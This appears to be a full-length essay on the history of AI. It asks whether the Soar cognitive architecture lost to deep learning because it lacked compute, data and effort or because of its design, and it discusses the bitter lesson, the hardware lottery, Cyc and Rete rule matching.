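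Early luck can have the same effect. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of steam and petrol cars. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers switched, and the lead grew. Later engineering studies suggested that a fully developed steam car might have been as good or better. Arthur expects that many discarded technologies might have beaten the winners if they had been developed as much.

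Although good technologies can lose this way, a particular loser may not have been good. Even the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. The economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with QWERTY although the later Dvorak keyboard was better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the most dramatic evidence for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put its advantage at only two to six per cent. They also argued that someone who can foresee that a technology will end up better than its rival has a reason to pay for its early losses and profit later. Puffert answers that people usually lack such foresight about new and unproven techniques, and this was surely true of AI in the 1980s.

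The history in Sutton's essay also counts against lock-in as an explanation. Search and learning correspond to technique B in Arthur's example. They started behind and many researchers preferred the alternative, but they won anyway, helped by computers that kept getting cheaper whether or not AI researchers bought them. So AI research seems easier to change than a railway gauge, because a small group can keep working on an unpopular method until it pays off, while a new railway line has to fit the neighbouring tracks. Soar's developers did keep working, and their computers got cheaper too, so Soar's failure to recover is at least mild evidence of weakness.

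### History ran once

Nobody has seen how Soar would have done with equal resources. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when they ask whether successful science could have reached different results. Contingentists think it could have, while inevitabilists think that any successful investigation of the same subject would have reached roughly the same results. Aylward's *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* points out that one may take different sides for different episodes. For example, someone could think that Soar lost by accident but that hand-written rules for speech recognition were bound to lose.

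It also matters what an outcome was contingent on. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, uses the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life. The replay might come out differently because history is random, or only because someone had changed the starting conditions. The resource explanation requires only the second possibility, since according to it Soar's decline depended on funding, hardware and data. Martin reports that the philosopher Howard Sankey includes research funding in what the discovery of continental drift depended on, and even inevitabilists accept that much.

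Bouterse (2022), in *Contingentism for historians*, proposes asking only whether an alternative was historically possible, without requiring that it would have been equally successful. That would make the question too easy for Soar, because a funding agency could clearly have given the project more money. People disagree about whether a better-funded Soar would have kept up with deep learning.

Kinzel's *State of the field* describes an exchange in which inevitabilists tell contingentists to "put up or shut up", that is, to produce the successful alternative. Contingentists can point to a rival that scientists dropped at an early stage, but inevitabilists will reply that scientists probably had good reasons to drop it and that little would have come of it. A defender of Soar faces the same reply, because Soar's early successes show that it was a serious candidate but not what it would have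 become.

The inevitabilist's claim can become empty. Ole Rømer's seventeenth-century work on the speed of light led to a figure of about 140,000 miles per second, well short of the modern 186,000. Saying that he would have got the right answer with modern instruments and no mistakes is saying little more than that people who do what we did will find what we found. "Soar would have lost even with equal resources" can be empty in the same way. If equal resources means the same chips, training text and engineers that deep learning used, the conditions already suit deep learning. Soar might have needed different hardware or a different kind of data, and it isn't obvious what an equal amount of those would be.

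Historians have tried small experiments to explore how the past might have gone differently. Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, reports on a genetics course he taught as if the biologist W. F. R. Weldon had won his dispute with the followers of Gregor Mendel in the early 1900s. The aim was to find out what biology and its students might then be like. According to a review, *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance* (2025), students on this course were less deterministic about genes afterward than students on the standard one, though differences between the groups make the result hard to interpret. The course tested what students came to believe, but it didn't test whether Weldon's biology would have made as many discoveries. Soar is a more promising subject in this respect, because the program still runs and somebody could give it more resources.

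### Weak in general, or just badly designed?

The calculations above also combine the bitter-lesson and particular-design explanations, because under either one Soar would have lost even with equal resources.

Fairfield and Charman use a murder case to show why each rival explanation needs its own calculation. The police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove counts heavily against A. If the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, the glove counts for much less. We therefore can't say how probable the glove would be if A were innocent until we specify who else might have committed the murder.

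So we can divide the original 50% for "weak" equally between the bitter-lesson explanation and the particular-design explanation, leaving 50% for "competitive". If the decline has a probability of 0.95 under each of the first two and 0.80 under the third, belief in each of the first two rises from 25% to about 27%. If resources had been equal, with 0.20 in place of 0.80, each would have reached only about 41%, so even a fair defeat for Soar would have left the bitter-lesson explanation less likely than not.

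When a program built on an architecture fails, the fault could lie in the rules that people added, one replaceable mechanism or the whole approach, and it is hard to tell which. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, accepts that one can't directly falsify an architecture. He would judge architectures as what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called research programmes, by how well their guiding ideas direct further development. By that standard, a defender of Soar may replace a faulty mechanism and carry on, but has to show that such replacements advance the research.

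The failure of many different designs would be better evidence against hand-built structure than the failure of one. None of the roughly three hundred cognitive architectures became the main route to general AI. Their mechanisms varied widely, so a single mechanism, such as Soar's rule matching, is less likely to explain the failure. But only a few of the architectures aimed at general AI, and those few could have shared design ideas and a shortage of money. The three hundred therefore provide far fewer than three hundred independent tests.

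### Does the pattern in other fields help?

A supporter of the bitter lesson can reply that the case for it doesn't depend on Soar. General methods also won in chess, Go, speech and vision, and a pattern across many fields is stronger evidence than any one defeat. Unlike Soar's decline alone, the pattern can also separate the bitter lesson from the explanation that Soar's particular design was at fault, because Soar's rule matching had nothing to do with the failure of hand-built speech recognisers.

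The strength of the pattern depends on how the cases were selected and how independent they are. Suppose, again only for illustration, that general methods win 90% of contests if the lesson is true and 50% if it is false. In four independent contests picked at random, they would win all four with a probability of about 0.66 if the lesson is true and 0.06 if it is false. Seeing four wins would therefore raise someone's confidence in the lesson from 50% to about 91%.

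Sutton chose his examples in 2019, when he already knew which methods had won, and he picked "some of the most prominent" cases of researchers learning the lesson late. If there had been twenty contests and general methods had won only half, an author looking for four wins would almost certainly have found them, so four wins found that way would be almost no evidence. Sutton's list is stronger evidence than that, because chess, Go, speech and vision were major goals of AI long before anyone knew the results. But he doesn't count the fields where hand-built knowledge remained competitive.

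Later lists have the same weakness. A blog post by Nottingham adds five cases, in text search, image recognition, speech recognition, control of simulated agents, and protein structure prediction. She says that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight", which fairly describes how people find such examples. She promises five counterexamples in a later post. Her protein case also depended on a public database to which researchers had been adding data in a standard format for decades.

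The cases are also not independent. Sutton's all depended on cheaper computation, and deep learning spread from field to field. In four of Nottingham's five cases, the winning system used a transformer. This is good evidence that the transformer is a general method, as Sutton would hope, but these four wins are closer to one invention succeeding four times than to four separate defeats for hand-built structure. If the first of Sutton's four wins had guaranteed the rest, they would count as a single win and raise someone's confidence from 50% to only about 64%.

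If one accepts the made-up probabilities and ignores selection, the true figure should be between 64% and 91%. Kinzel quotes Radick's principle that a result looks more inevitable the more separate paths lead to it, and the more independent those paths are. His example is the three botanists who rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900. They shared influences and had all known of Mendel's work at earlier stages of their research, so their paths were less independent than they seem. Sutton's cases are more independent in one respect, because they involved different methods in different decades, before deep learning took over. Statistical models decided the speech contest of the 1970s, and search with special hardware decided the 1997 chess match. Both relied on cheap computation, but that is the mechanism the lesson proposes, so it doesn't count against the lesson as a shared accident would.

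The pattern in other fields therefore deserves real weight, but as a reason to think Soar was weak before considering its decline. Suppose this pattern has made someone 80% confident that Soar would have lost with equal resources. If the resource gap was unrelated to merit, the decline raises that confidence only to about 83%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from chess, Go, speech and vision, where the losing systems had built-in knowledge of a single task. Those cases are evidence about Soar only if a general-purpose architecture fails for the same reasons.

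## Were cognitive architectures starved of compute, data and engineering effort?

By 2025 the gap in compute was enormous. Training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. A Soar agent running nonstop for a year on one ordinary processor core, at three billion operations a second, would use about 10¹⁷ operations, or about one five-billionth as many.

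Interest in purely symbolic architectures was already falling by the mid-1990s, though. If a shortage of resources caused the decline, the resource gap should have existed by then, so a large gap today is not enough to support this explanation.

### Compute

In 1990 there was hardly any gap. In his memoir *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) recalls developing the first version of chunking on a VAX-11/780 minicomputer and a Xerox Alto, an early personal computer. His program for the board game Othello, which played at world-championship level, ran on a machine that Carnegie Mellon then considered "large". It executed fewer than two million instructions per second and had a little over two megabytes of memory.

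*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the computation used to train 123 milestone systems. Until about 2010, training computation doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the general improvement in chips. The trend line passes through about 10¹¹ operations in 1990, roughly the number of instructions the Carnegie Mellon machine could execute in a day.

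This comparison is crude, because one arithmetic operation can take several instructions and the early part of the trend is based on only 19 systems spread over 58 years. But even if the figure for 1990 is ten times too low, the older machine could have trained a typical learning system of that year in weeks. Soar researchers had access to that much computation.

The gap opened later. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010. Their trend lines reach between 4 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations by 2012, depending on whether they include the very largest models. In late 2015 companies began to train models that used a hundred to a thousand times more compute than the existing trend. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

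Nobody publishes comparable compute figures for Soar or ACT-R, partly because they would mean little. A neural network needs a great deal of computation for training before anyone can use it, whereas a hand-written rule uses computation only when it runs. TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot, ran with learning switched off, so it had no training phase in which its developers could have used more compute.

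### Data

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read postcodes from 7,291 images of handwritten digits. By 2012 ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition, contained 1.2 million labelled photographs. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion.

Cognitive architectures worked with little data. TacAir-Soar ran on 5,000 to 8,000 hand-written rules. ACT-R's users mostly modelled psychology experiments in which someone looks at letters or numbers on a screen and presses keys. These experiments each yield a fairly small set of response times and errors.

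Soar's developers could have downloaded the web as easily as anyone else, so "starved" is a poor description of this gap. They didn't do so partly because some leading researchers thought it was irrelevant. As late as 2017, Langley wrote that gradual statistical learning probably has "only a minor role in intelligence", since rats, pigeons and insects do it too. He thought better statistical techniques were unlikely to extend what architectures could do. Not everyone in the field agreed, and Rosenbloom was adding neural networks to Sigma, the architecture he developed after Soar. But to the extent that researchers shared Langley's view, they chose to work without large amounts of data.

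The other reason is technical. Langley gives a short story in which John, who wants a raise, tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Readers see at once that this is blackmail, although it is never stated. A traditional architecture can represent every fact in the story, but its rules fire only when all of their conditions match, and some of the conditions for recognizing blackmail have to be assumed. More text would not have removed this limitation. An architecture that had it could not have made much use of the web, so the lack of data was partly a result of the design.

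Some data was in a form that suited cognitive architectures. Knowledge graphs are large databases of facts about named things and the relations between them, and several are free. Rosenbloom says that not trying to combine Sigma with one of them was among the project's biggest misses.

### Effort

Soar received a respectable amount of effort by academic standards. By the early 1990s, according to Rosenbloom, more than a hundred people on several continents were doing research with it. But Newell died in 1992, Rosenbloom moved on at the end of the decade, and Laird has led the project alone for about 25 years. The group that built Sigma was much smaller, consisting of Rosenbloom, a deputy and a few students and programmers. ACT-R's community grew to about a hundred active researchers and then levelled off.

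Much of this effort was not cumulative. A doctoral student could spend about two years learning an architecture before doing much with it. ACT-R's main version is written in Lisp, which was a standard language for AI when the project began but is now known by few students. Its users also have to follow its theory. For example, a model that needs to add two numbers must recall the answer or count up to it as a person would, rather than have the computer add them. This makes sense for psychology, but it makes building models slow.

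Finished models also don't combine easily. In practice, a hundred ACT-R models of different tasks are more like a hundred separate programs than one program with a hundred skills. Researchers further divided their time among well over a hundred architectures. By contrast, deep learning researchers can often start work on a new task from a trained network's existing weights, so each project can build on the last. More people would have helped cognitive architectures, but probably by less than the same number helped deep learning.

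| | Compute | Data | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soar and its forerunners, 1980s to early 1990s | Shared machines, some running under 2 million instructions per second | Hand-written rules and practice on single tasks | Over 100 researchers by the early 1990s |
| Neural networks, about 1990 | About 10¹¹ operations per training run | 7,291 images of digits | Small university and industrial groups |
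| Neural networks, 2012 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations | 1.2 million photographs | Three authors on the key paper |
| Neural networks, 2024 to 2025 | Up to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Over 15 trillion tokens | Companies with thousands of staff |
| Soar and ACT-R, recent years | Ordinary computers | Mostly hand-written rules and facts | About 100 active researchers on ACT-R, and one long-term leader on Soar |

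### Who was ahead when resources were closer?

The two approaches started out close to each other. Rosenbloom spent 1978–79 as a visiting student at the University of California, San Diego, the same year David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton began the work there that revived neural networks. Hinton later served on Rosenbloom's thesis committee.

If either side was starved at that time, it was neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that single-layer networks could not do certain things. Others read too much into the result, which by Rosenbloom's account effectively suppressed the approach for a decade. Symbolic AI enjoyed a commercial boom in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules. Governments spent heavily too. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme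 to build computers for logical reasoning. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over a decade.

Little of this money went to Soar, so it doesn't show that Soar was well funded. But it makes it hard to argue that symbolic AI in general lost because neural networks had better funding from the start. Neural networks became popular again after 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an effective way to train networks with several layers, but by the late 1990s many machine learning researchers had turned to other statistical methods.

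Nobody ran Soar and a neural network on a common set of tasks in those years, so we can't compare them directly. Networks were better at perception, such as reading digits. In demonstrations, Soar could plan, solve puzzles, improve with practice, handle some English and control a robot. In 1990, someone could reasonably have guessed that Soar was closer to general AI. Soar did well while resources were similar, which fits the resource explanation. But it fits the bitter lesson just as well, because Sutton says that built-in structure always helps at first.

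In the mid-1990s, Soar received substantial military funding, which paid for TacAir-Soar and for a similar project in which Rosenbloom's group modelled helicopter pilots and their commanders. Yet Rosenbloom writes that by the end of this work his basic research programme was "moribund". He could find no way to make further progress with Soar while keeping it simple and elegant, and he left cognitive architecture research for a decade. Laird continued by dropping the rule that each major capability should have at most one module, which allowed Soar's newer memories and learning methods to be added.

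Rosenbloom, one of Soar's founders, ran out of ideas for it when its funding was relatively good, about fifteen years before deep learning became a serious competitor. That is some evidence against the resource explanation, but not strong evidence, because the money paid for simulated pilots and not for research on learning, and Rosenbloom says his own burnout was partly to blame. Some of his later funding was also more generous than "starved" suggests. The US Army supported Sigma for about a decade with stable money for basic research, which let him take the project in whatever direction he wanted.

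The result that shifted the field toward neural networks was also cheap to produce. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet competition. They had trained it for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Any group working on Soar could have afforded the same cards.

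Sevilla and colleagues date the jump in scale to late 2015 and attribute it to the training budgets of large corporations. By then, those corporations had seen that bigger networks with more data gave better results. The later gap in resources was therefore at least partly a consequence of neural networks' earlier results, rather than a separate explanation for the decline of cognitive architectures.

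This does not fully settle the matter, because AlexNet beat vision systems that used hand-designed features, not Soar. Investors never saw Soar lose such a comparison. They saw another method improve rapidly and invested in it, and they had no similar curve of Soar's performance over time.

### The hardware lottery

Those two graphics cards can also support the resource explanation, since no one in AI, including Hinton, had arranged for them to exist. *The Hardware Lottery*, by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020), argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can also look like a failure for decades because the right machine for it doesn't exist yet.

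Hooker gives the early example of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never built it, partly because nobody could make the parts precisely enough. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential ideas, including the training method and convolution, by the end of the 1980s, but the networks only became dominant in the 2010s. Hooker calls the intervening years the "lost decades" and attributes them largely to hardware. Training a network mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes a huge number of simple sums that don't depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few of these at a time, while a graphics processor does thousands at once, because drawing a video game requires the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012, for example, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to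 recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Software matters in the same way. AI researchers in the 1980s mostly worked in Lisp and Prolog, languages designed for manipulating symbols, which made symbolic programs easy to write and neural networks awkward. Today the common tools favour neural networks, but unusual kinds of network are still at a disadvantage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which are designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Some of their operations run badly on chips and software tuned for standard networks. A blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, takes up her argument and describes an idea that doesn't suit present chips as "at best a high-risk long shot."

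The hardware lottery favoured Soar for most of its history. Ordinary processors are well suited to programs that compare symbols, follow links in memory and decide what to do next, and they got thousands of times faster between 1980 and 2010. The popular programming languages suited Soar as well. Symbolic AI even got special hardware in the 1980s, in the form of Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation's computers for logic programming. On Hooker's own account, neural networks had the wrong hardware during those decades. Soar had about 25 years of favourable hardware, but it did not get far enough ahead in that time to make the later change in hardware irrelevant.

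It may also have been only partly a lottery. The mass market for video games was certainly luck for AI, but it was less of an accident that cheap computation came as many simple operations done in parallel. Chips that work this way are easier to make fast because they use little of their circuitry for selecting and scheduling instructions. If this is right, a method that can use parallel computation has a lasting advantage, which is much of what Sutton means by a method that scales. Soar might have shared this advantage if rule matching could have made good use of parallel chips, which several groups tried to achieve in the 1980s.

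Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out what would have happened with different hardware. She shows that a good idea can lose because the available hardware doesn't suit it, as neural networks did for a time. To show that this happened to Soar, someone would have to name the hardware on which Soar would have done much better.

In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Among other evidence, she notes that Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, with about 8 billion adjustable weights each, outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, which have more than twenty times as many.

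But the number of weights is a poor measure of compute. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token of training text. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ to train on about 366 billion. The smaller model used more compute because it was trained on more text. Falcon is a better example for Hooker, since it used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and still did worse.

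She is right that compute can be used well or badly, and it is wrong to read the bitter lesson as "more compute always wins." But this does little to support the case for cognitive architectures. All four models are transformers that learned from text, and the smaller ones outperformed the larger ones because they were trained better, not because they had hand-written rules or extra modules. Meanwhile, the leading companies have kept scaling up their largest training runs, and their models have kept improving.

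### Cyc

One project did get decades of sustained work on hand-built knowledge. Cyc is a huge collection of common-sense statements, written in a formal language, with programs that draw conclusions from them. One of its best-known examples is that once people die they stop buying things. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at an industrial research consortium in Texas and later ran it as a company, Cycorp, until his death in 2023. (Rosenbloom's first job as a graduate student, in 1976, was on the Lenat project that became Cyc's predecessor.)

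Lenat planned for people to type in enough knowledge for Cyc to learn the rest by reading, which he hoped it would start doing in the 1990s. In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), he reported that a "person-century" of effort had produced about a million hand-made axioms. Yuxi Liu (2025), in an obituary of the project, puts the eventual totals at about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million assertions.

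Cyc was useful. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to turn medical researchers' questions, typed in English, into precise searches of its patient database. Cycorp also found enough government and commercial customers to survive for decades. But Cyc never could learn most of what it needed by reading, and it never came close to general intelligence. Language models now handle everyday English and common sense far more broadly than Cyc did, without anyone typing in the facts one by one.

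In 1995 Cyc had about 10,000 axioms for each person-year. Between then and the end of the project, it gained about 29 million assertions for another 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 for each. These numbers are rough, since Cycorp's staff also wrote software and worked for customers, and the two counts may not include the same things. Still, if Cyc had become able to learn for itself, output per person should have risen enormously. It seems to have risen by about half over almost thirty years, while computers became thousands of times faster. This suggests that Cyc relied on what Sutton would call a method that scales with human input and not with computation.

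Cyc is therefore a serious problem for the view that Soar only needed more people to write rules. By the end, Cyc had received perhaps twenty times as many person-years of work as it had by 1995, and it had several thousand times as many statements as TacAir-Soar had rules, but it did not gain general ability.

Cyc is a much less direct test of Soar itself, because it is a knowledge base and not a cognitive architecture. It has no equivalent of Soar's cycle of proposing and selecting operators, and it wasn't built to improve through practice at acting in the world. Lenat put almost all his effort into content, while Soar's designers worked mainly on mechanism. Cyc's budget also averaged only about $5 million a year, which is small by the standards of modern AI, so it tests long effort and not large amounts of compute. A well-funded Soar might have avoided Cyc's problem if it could learn most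 of its own knowledge, but it would have needed a learning method that kept working as the number of rules grew into the millions.

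## Could Soar have turned more computing power into more ability?

In the mid-1990s Robert Doorenbos, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, fed training examples to a small Soar program until it had learned more than a million rules, without a significant increase in the computation needed to match them. But the program only sorted artificial examples into twelve classes, so the number of rules is weak evidence of how much it could do.

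With more computing power, Soar could look further ahead at an impasse, or practise on more problems and learn more chunks. Both depend on how quickly Soar can find which rules apply. It has to do this at every step, and in rule-based programs this matching can take 90% or more of the running time.

### How Soar finds the rules that apply

Soar uses the Rete algorithm. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) explains it with a rule that looks for a stack of two blocks to the left of a red block. The rule has three conditions: some block *x* is on *y*, *y* is left of *z*, and *z* is red. Working memory holds nine facts. B1 is on both B2 and B3, which are on the table. B2 is left of B3, and B3 is left of B4. B1 and B3 are red, and B2 is blue.

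Rete first lists the facts that fit each condition. Four facts fit "*x* is on *y*", two fit "*y* is left of *z*", and two fit "*z* is red". It then joins the first two lists wherever *y* is the same in both, which leaves two partial matches: B1 on B2 with B2 left of B3, and B1 on B3 with B3 left of B4. Finally, it joins these with the list of red things. B3 is red, so the first partial match is complete and the rule can fire. The second stays incomplete because working memory does not contain the fact that B4 is red.

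Rete is fast because it keeps the lists and partial matches from one step to the next. If somebody paints B4 red, Rete adds one fact to the third list, compares it with the two stored partial matches, and finds the second complete match without repeating the earlier work. It also saves work when several rules begin with the same conditions, because those rules share lists and joins.

However, the number of partial matches can grow exponentially with the number of objects a rule picks. *CORGI* (Weitekamp, 2025) gives the example of a rule that picks any five objects from the 100 in working memory. There are 100 choices for each object, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations, and storing them would take 400 gigabytes. A rule that picked two objects would have only 10,000 combinations.

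A programmer who notices this can split the rule into five rules that pick one object each and fire in turn, but nobody does this for a rule that Soar learns. Tambe and Newell (1988), in *Some Chunks Are Expensive*, found that chunking reduced the number of steps Soar took, but individual chunks could make each step significantly slower.

For example, suppose Soar is looking for a route on a grid of streets, and good advice about which way to turn lets it find a ten-step route without a mistake. The resulting chunk's conditions describe ten connected streets leading from the start to the goal. They leave out the advice, because it affected which turns Soar tried but not whether the route worked. This makes the chunk more general, since it fits any ten-step route. But without the advice to guide it, Rete may have to examine every ten-step path from the start to match the chunk. With four exits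 at each junction, there are about a million of these paths (4¹⁰), whereas Soar originally took only ten steps.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, proposed to prevent this by limiting what working memory could contain. Each object could have only one value for each attribute, so B1 could not be on both B2 and B3. Each variable in a rule would then have at most one possible value, and the work of matching a rule would grow only in proportion to its length. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* says the drawback is that a program may need many more rules to do the same task.

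### When learning makes a program slower

Even if each rule takes little computation to check, checking a large number of them can take a lot. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) worked on Prodigy, another program that learned rules to guide its problem solving. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, they stated the general condition that, over time, the benefit of using learned knowledge must outweigh the computation spent checking whether it applies. A system that fails this condition has what Minton called the utility problem.

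The arithmetic is simple:

total time = number of steps × time per step

If learning cuts the number of steps to a tenth but makes each step twenty times slower, the program takes twice as long.

One remedy was to learn less. Minton's version of Prodigy threw away rules that took more time to check than they saved, and other researchers switched learning off once performance peaked. Doorenbos objected that this solved the problem by ruling out what AI needed in the long run, a program that could accumulate vast amounts of knowledge. If every moderately large collection of rules slows a program down, a selective learner has to stop adding rules once it reaches that size.

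### Ten thousand learned rules

In 1992 Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell tested what would happen if Soar kept learning. Their program, Dispatcher-Soar, worked out how to get messages to the right people in an imaginary organisation of 61. A typical request was to reach everyone involved in marketing for a certain project, and the program had to consult an outside database to find out who could talk to whom. It began with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 randomly generated problems.

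The researchers set aside ten problems and tested Soar on them with the chunks from different numbers of practice problems. After all 200 practice problems, Soar needed about a seventh as many steps on the test problems as at the start. The number of steps followed a power law, falling by the same percentage with each doubling of practice. People's speed at many skills improves in the same way.

This is a scaling curve for Soar, with practice in place of computing power. If *N* is the number of practice problems and the number of steps is proportional to *N*⁻ᵇ, a sevenfold gain over 200 problems implies

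*b* = ln 7 ÷ ln 200 ≈ 0.37.

Soar would then need about 6.6 times as much practice to halve its steps again. A second sevenfold gain would require 200 times as many problems, or 40,000 in total. Computation would grow more slowly than the number of problems, because later problems take fewer steps. If the time per step stayed constant, 40,000 problems would take only about 29 times as much computation as the original 200. The original run took roughly a day of processing on a 1992 workstation, so the longer run would have taken about a month, and a modern computer could do it quickly.

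On this projection, more computing power would have helped a great deal. Doorenbos's later work lets us check this. He had a version of the same program solve 6,550 problems, nearly 33 times as many. The power law predicts that the number of steps would fall by a factor of about 25, but he measured a factor of 6, which is no better than after 200 problems.

The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 1992 test used ten problems chosen to include easy, medium and hard ones, and the later test used fifty from the random generator. But the difference between 25 and 6 is large, and Soar still had room to improve. It averaged about 156 steps per problem, while a chunk that stored the answer to an entire problem would have let it finish in four.

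Part of the reason may be that few chunks were useful more than once. In the first experiment, only 10.3% of the chunks fired on a later practice problem. This figure slightly understates their value, because chunks from the last few problems had little chance to fire, and some others did not fire because another chunk had already solved the larger problem. Even so, most of what Soar stored was too specific to help with the next 200 requests, although they all came from the same small organisation.

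### A hundred thousand learned rules

The 1992 experiment also left a slowdown unexplained. Doorenbos and colleagues measured match effort by counting partial matches, and the count did not grow as Soar learned. Yet the average time per step rose from 1.28 seconds by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks. A slowdown of that size hardly mattered, since a program that takes a seventh of the steps, with each taking 37% longer, still finishes in about a fifth of the time. But the time per step was rising linearly, while the savings from taking fewer steps were not.

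In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, Doorenbos (1993) showed that neither Rete nor its main rival, the Treat algorithm, scaled well to collections of this size. In Dispatcher, the cause was wasted work. Each join in Rete's network combines a list of facts with a list of partial matches. When a new fact arrives, Rete activates every join that uses it, even when the join's other list is empty and it therefore can't produce anything. These empty activations create no partial matches, so the 1992 count could not include them.

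Each empty activation takes almost no time, but the number of them grew with the number of rules. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) reports that in Dispatcher each change to working memory caused about 1,250 empty activations and only 20 useful ones, averaged over a run that ended with about 116,000 rules. Doorenbos's solution was to disconnect a join from one of its lists while the other is empty, and reconnect it when something is added to the empty list. If both lists are empty, he can disconnect only one, because otherwise nothing would ever reactivate the join. He proved that the best policy is to keep the join connected to whichever list became empty first. This reduced the average number of empty activations per change from 1,250 to 0.16.

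He called the new algorithm Rete/UL, for "unlinking", and tested it on seven Soar programs that several people had written for other purposes. Assembler modelled a person putting together circuit boards. Merle scheduled work at a car-windscreen factory, and Sched scheduled it in a simple two-machine workshop. Radar learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and two versions of a program called SCA learned to sort examples into categories. The seventh program was Dispatcher. Each program learned over 100,000 rules, and Doorenbos compared its performance on test problems before and after this learning. In the table, a speed of 2 means the program became twice as fast, and a speed below 1 means learning slowed it down.

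| Program | Factor by which steps fell | Speed after learning, ordinary Rete | Speed after learning, Rete/UL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembler | 22.0 | 0.49 | 4.33 |
| Dispatcher | 6.0 | 0.72 | 3.40 |
| Merle | 1.8 | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| Sched | 2.3 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| SCA-Fixed | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| SCA-Random | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Radar | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With ordinary Rete, all seven programs became slower than they had been before learning, five of them by more than ten times. Even Dispatcher slowed down, though at 10,000 rules it had still been well above its original speed. With Rete/UL, four programs became faster. The other three still slowed down, but they learned in order to classify more accurately, so a moderate loss of speed was acceptable.

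Rete/UL is good evidence against the idea that slow rule matching doomed Soar from the start. With it, one doctoral student removed most of the slowdown without changing how Soar reasons or learns. Programs with 100,000 rules ran 6 to 40 times faster than they had with ordinary Rete, measured by total running time, not just matching.

The gains from these rules were less impressive. Merle learned about 660 rules from each practice problem, but more than 100,000 rules made it only one and a half times as fast. Assembler gained the most, but it was tested on circuit boards it had already assembled during practice. Doorenbos considered this test fair because the program was meant to get faster at repeating a job, but it measures memory for old problems rather than skill at new ones.

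Doorenbos also conjectured that no representation can guarantee efficient matching if it lets rules test whatever combination of features they need. The two versions of SCA store their facts in the same way and learn the same kind of rule, but SCA-Fixed always uses the same features in the same order, while SCA-Random picks different ones each time. SCA-Fixed went on to learn a million rules, but SCA-Random kept slowing down as it learned, even with Rete/UL. So a designer can't tell whether a program will scale from how it represents the world alone. Doorenbos's own results were much better than the worst case his conjecture allows, but a company deciding whether to spend heavily on a bigger Soar would have wanted more assurance.

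### Could more processors have helped?

Matching can be split across parallel processors, with each checking a different rule. Anoop Gupta, who studied the idea at Carnegie Mellon, put the achievable speed-up at around 10 times, whereas researchers had initially expected 100 to 1,000. Both figures come from the abstract of a talk he gave, which Gerlach (1986) circulated as *Parallelism in Production Systems*.

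Gupta argued that giving every rule its own processor would leave most processors idle, because a change to working memory affects only a few rules. The affected rules also differ greatly in how much work they need. If one rule accounts for a third of the work, for instance, matching can't become more than three times faster, because the other processors finish early and wait. He proposed instead to divide the work within each rule into tasks of 50 to 100 machine instructions and spread them over 32 to 64 processors. In simulations, this gave speed-ups of 5 to 27 times.

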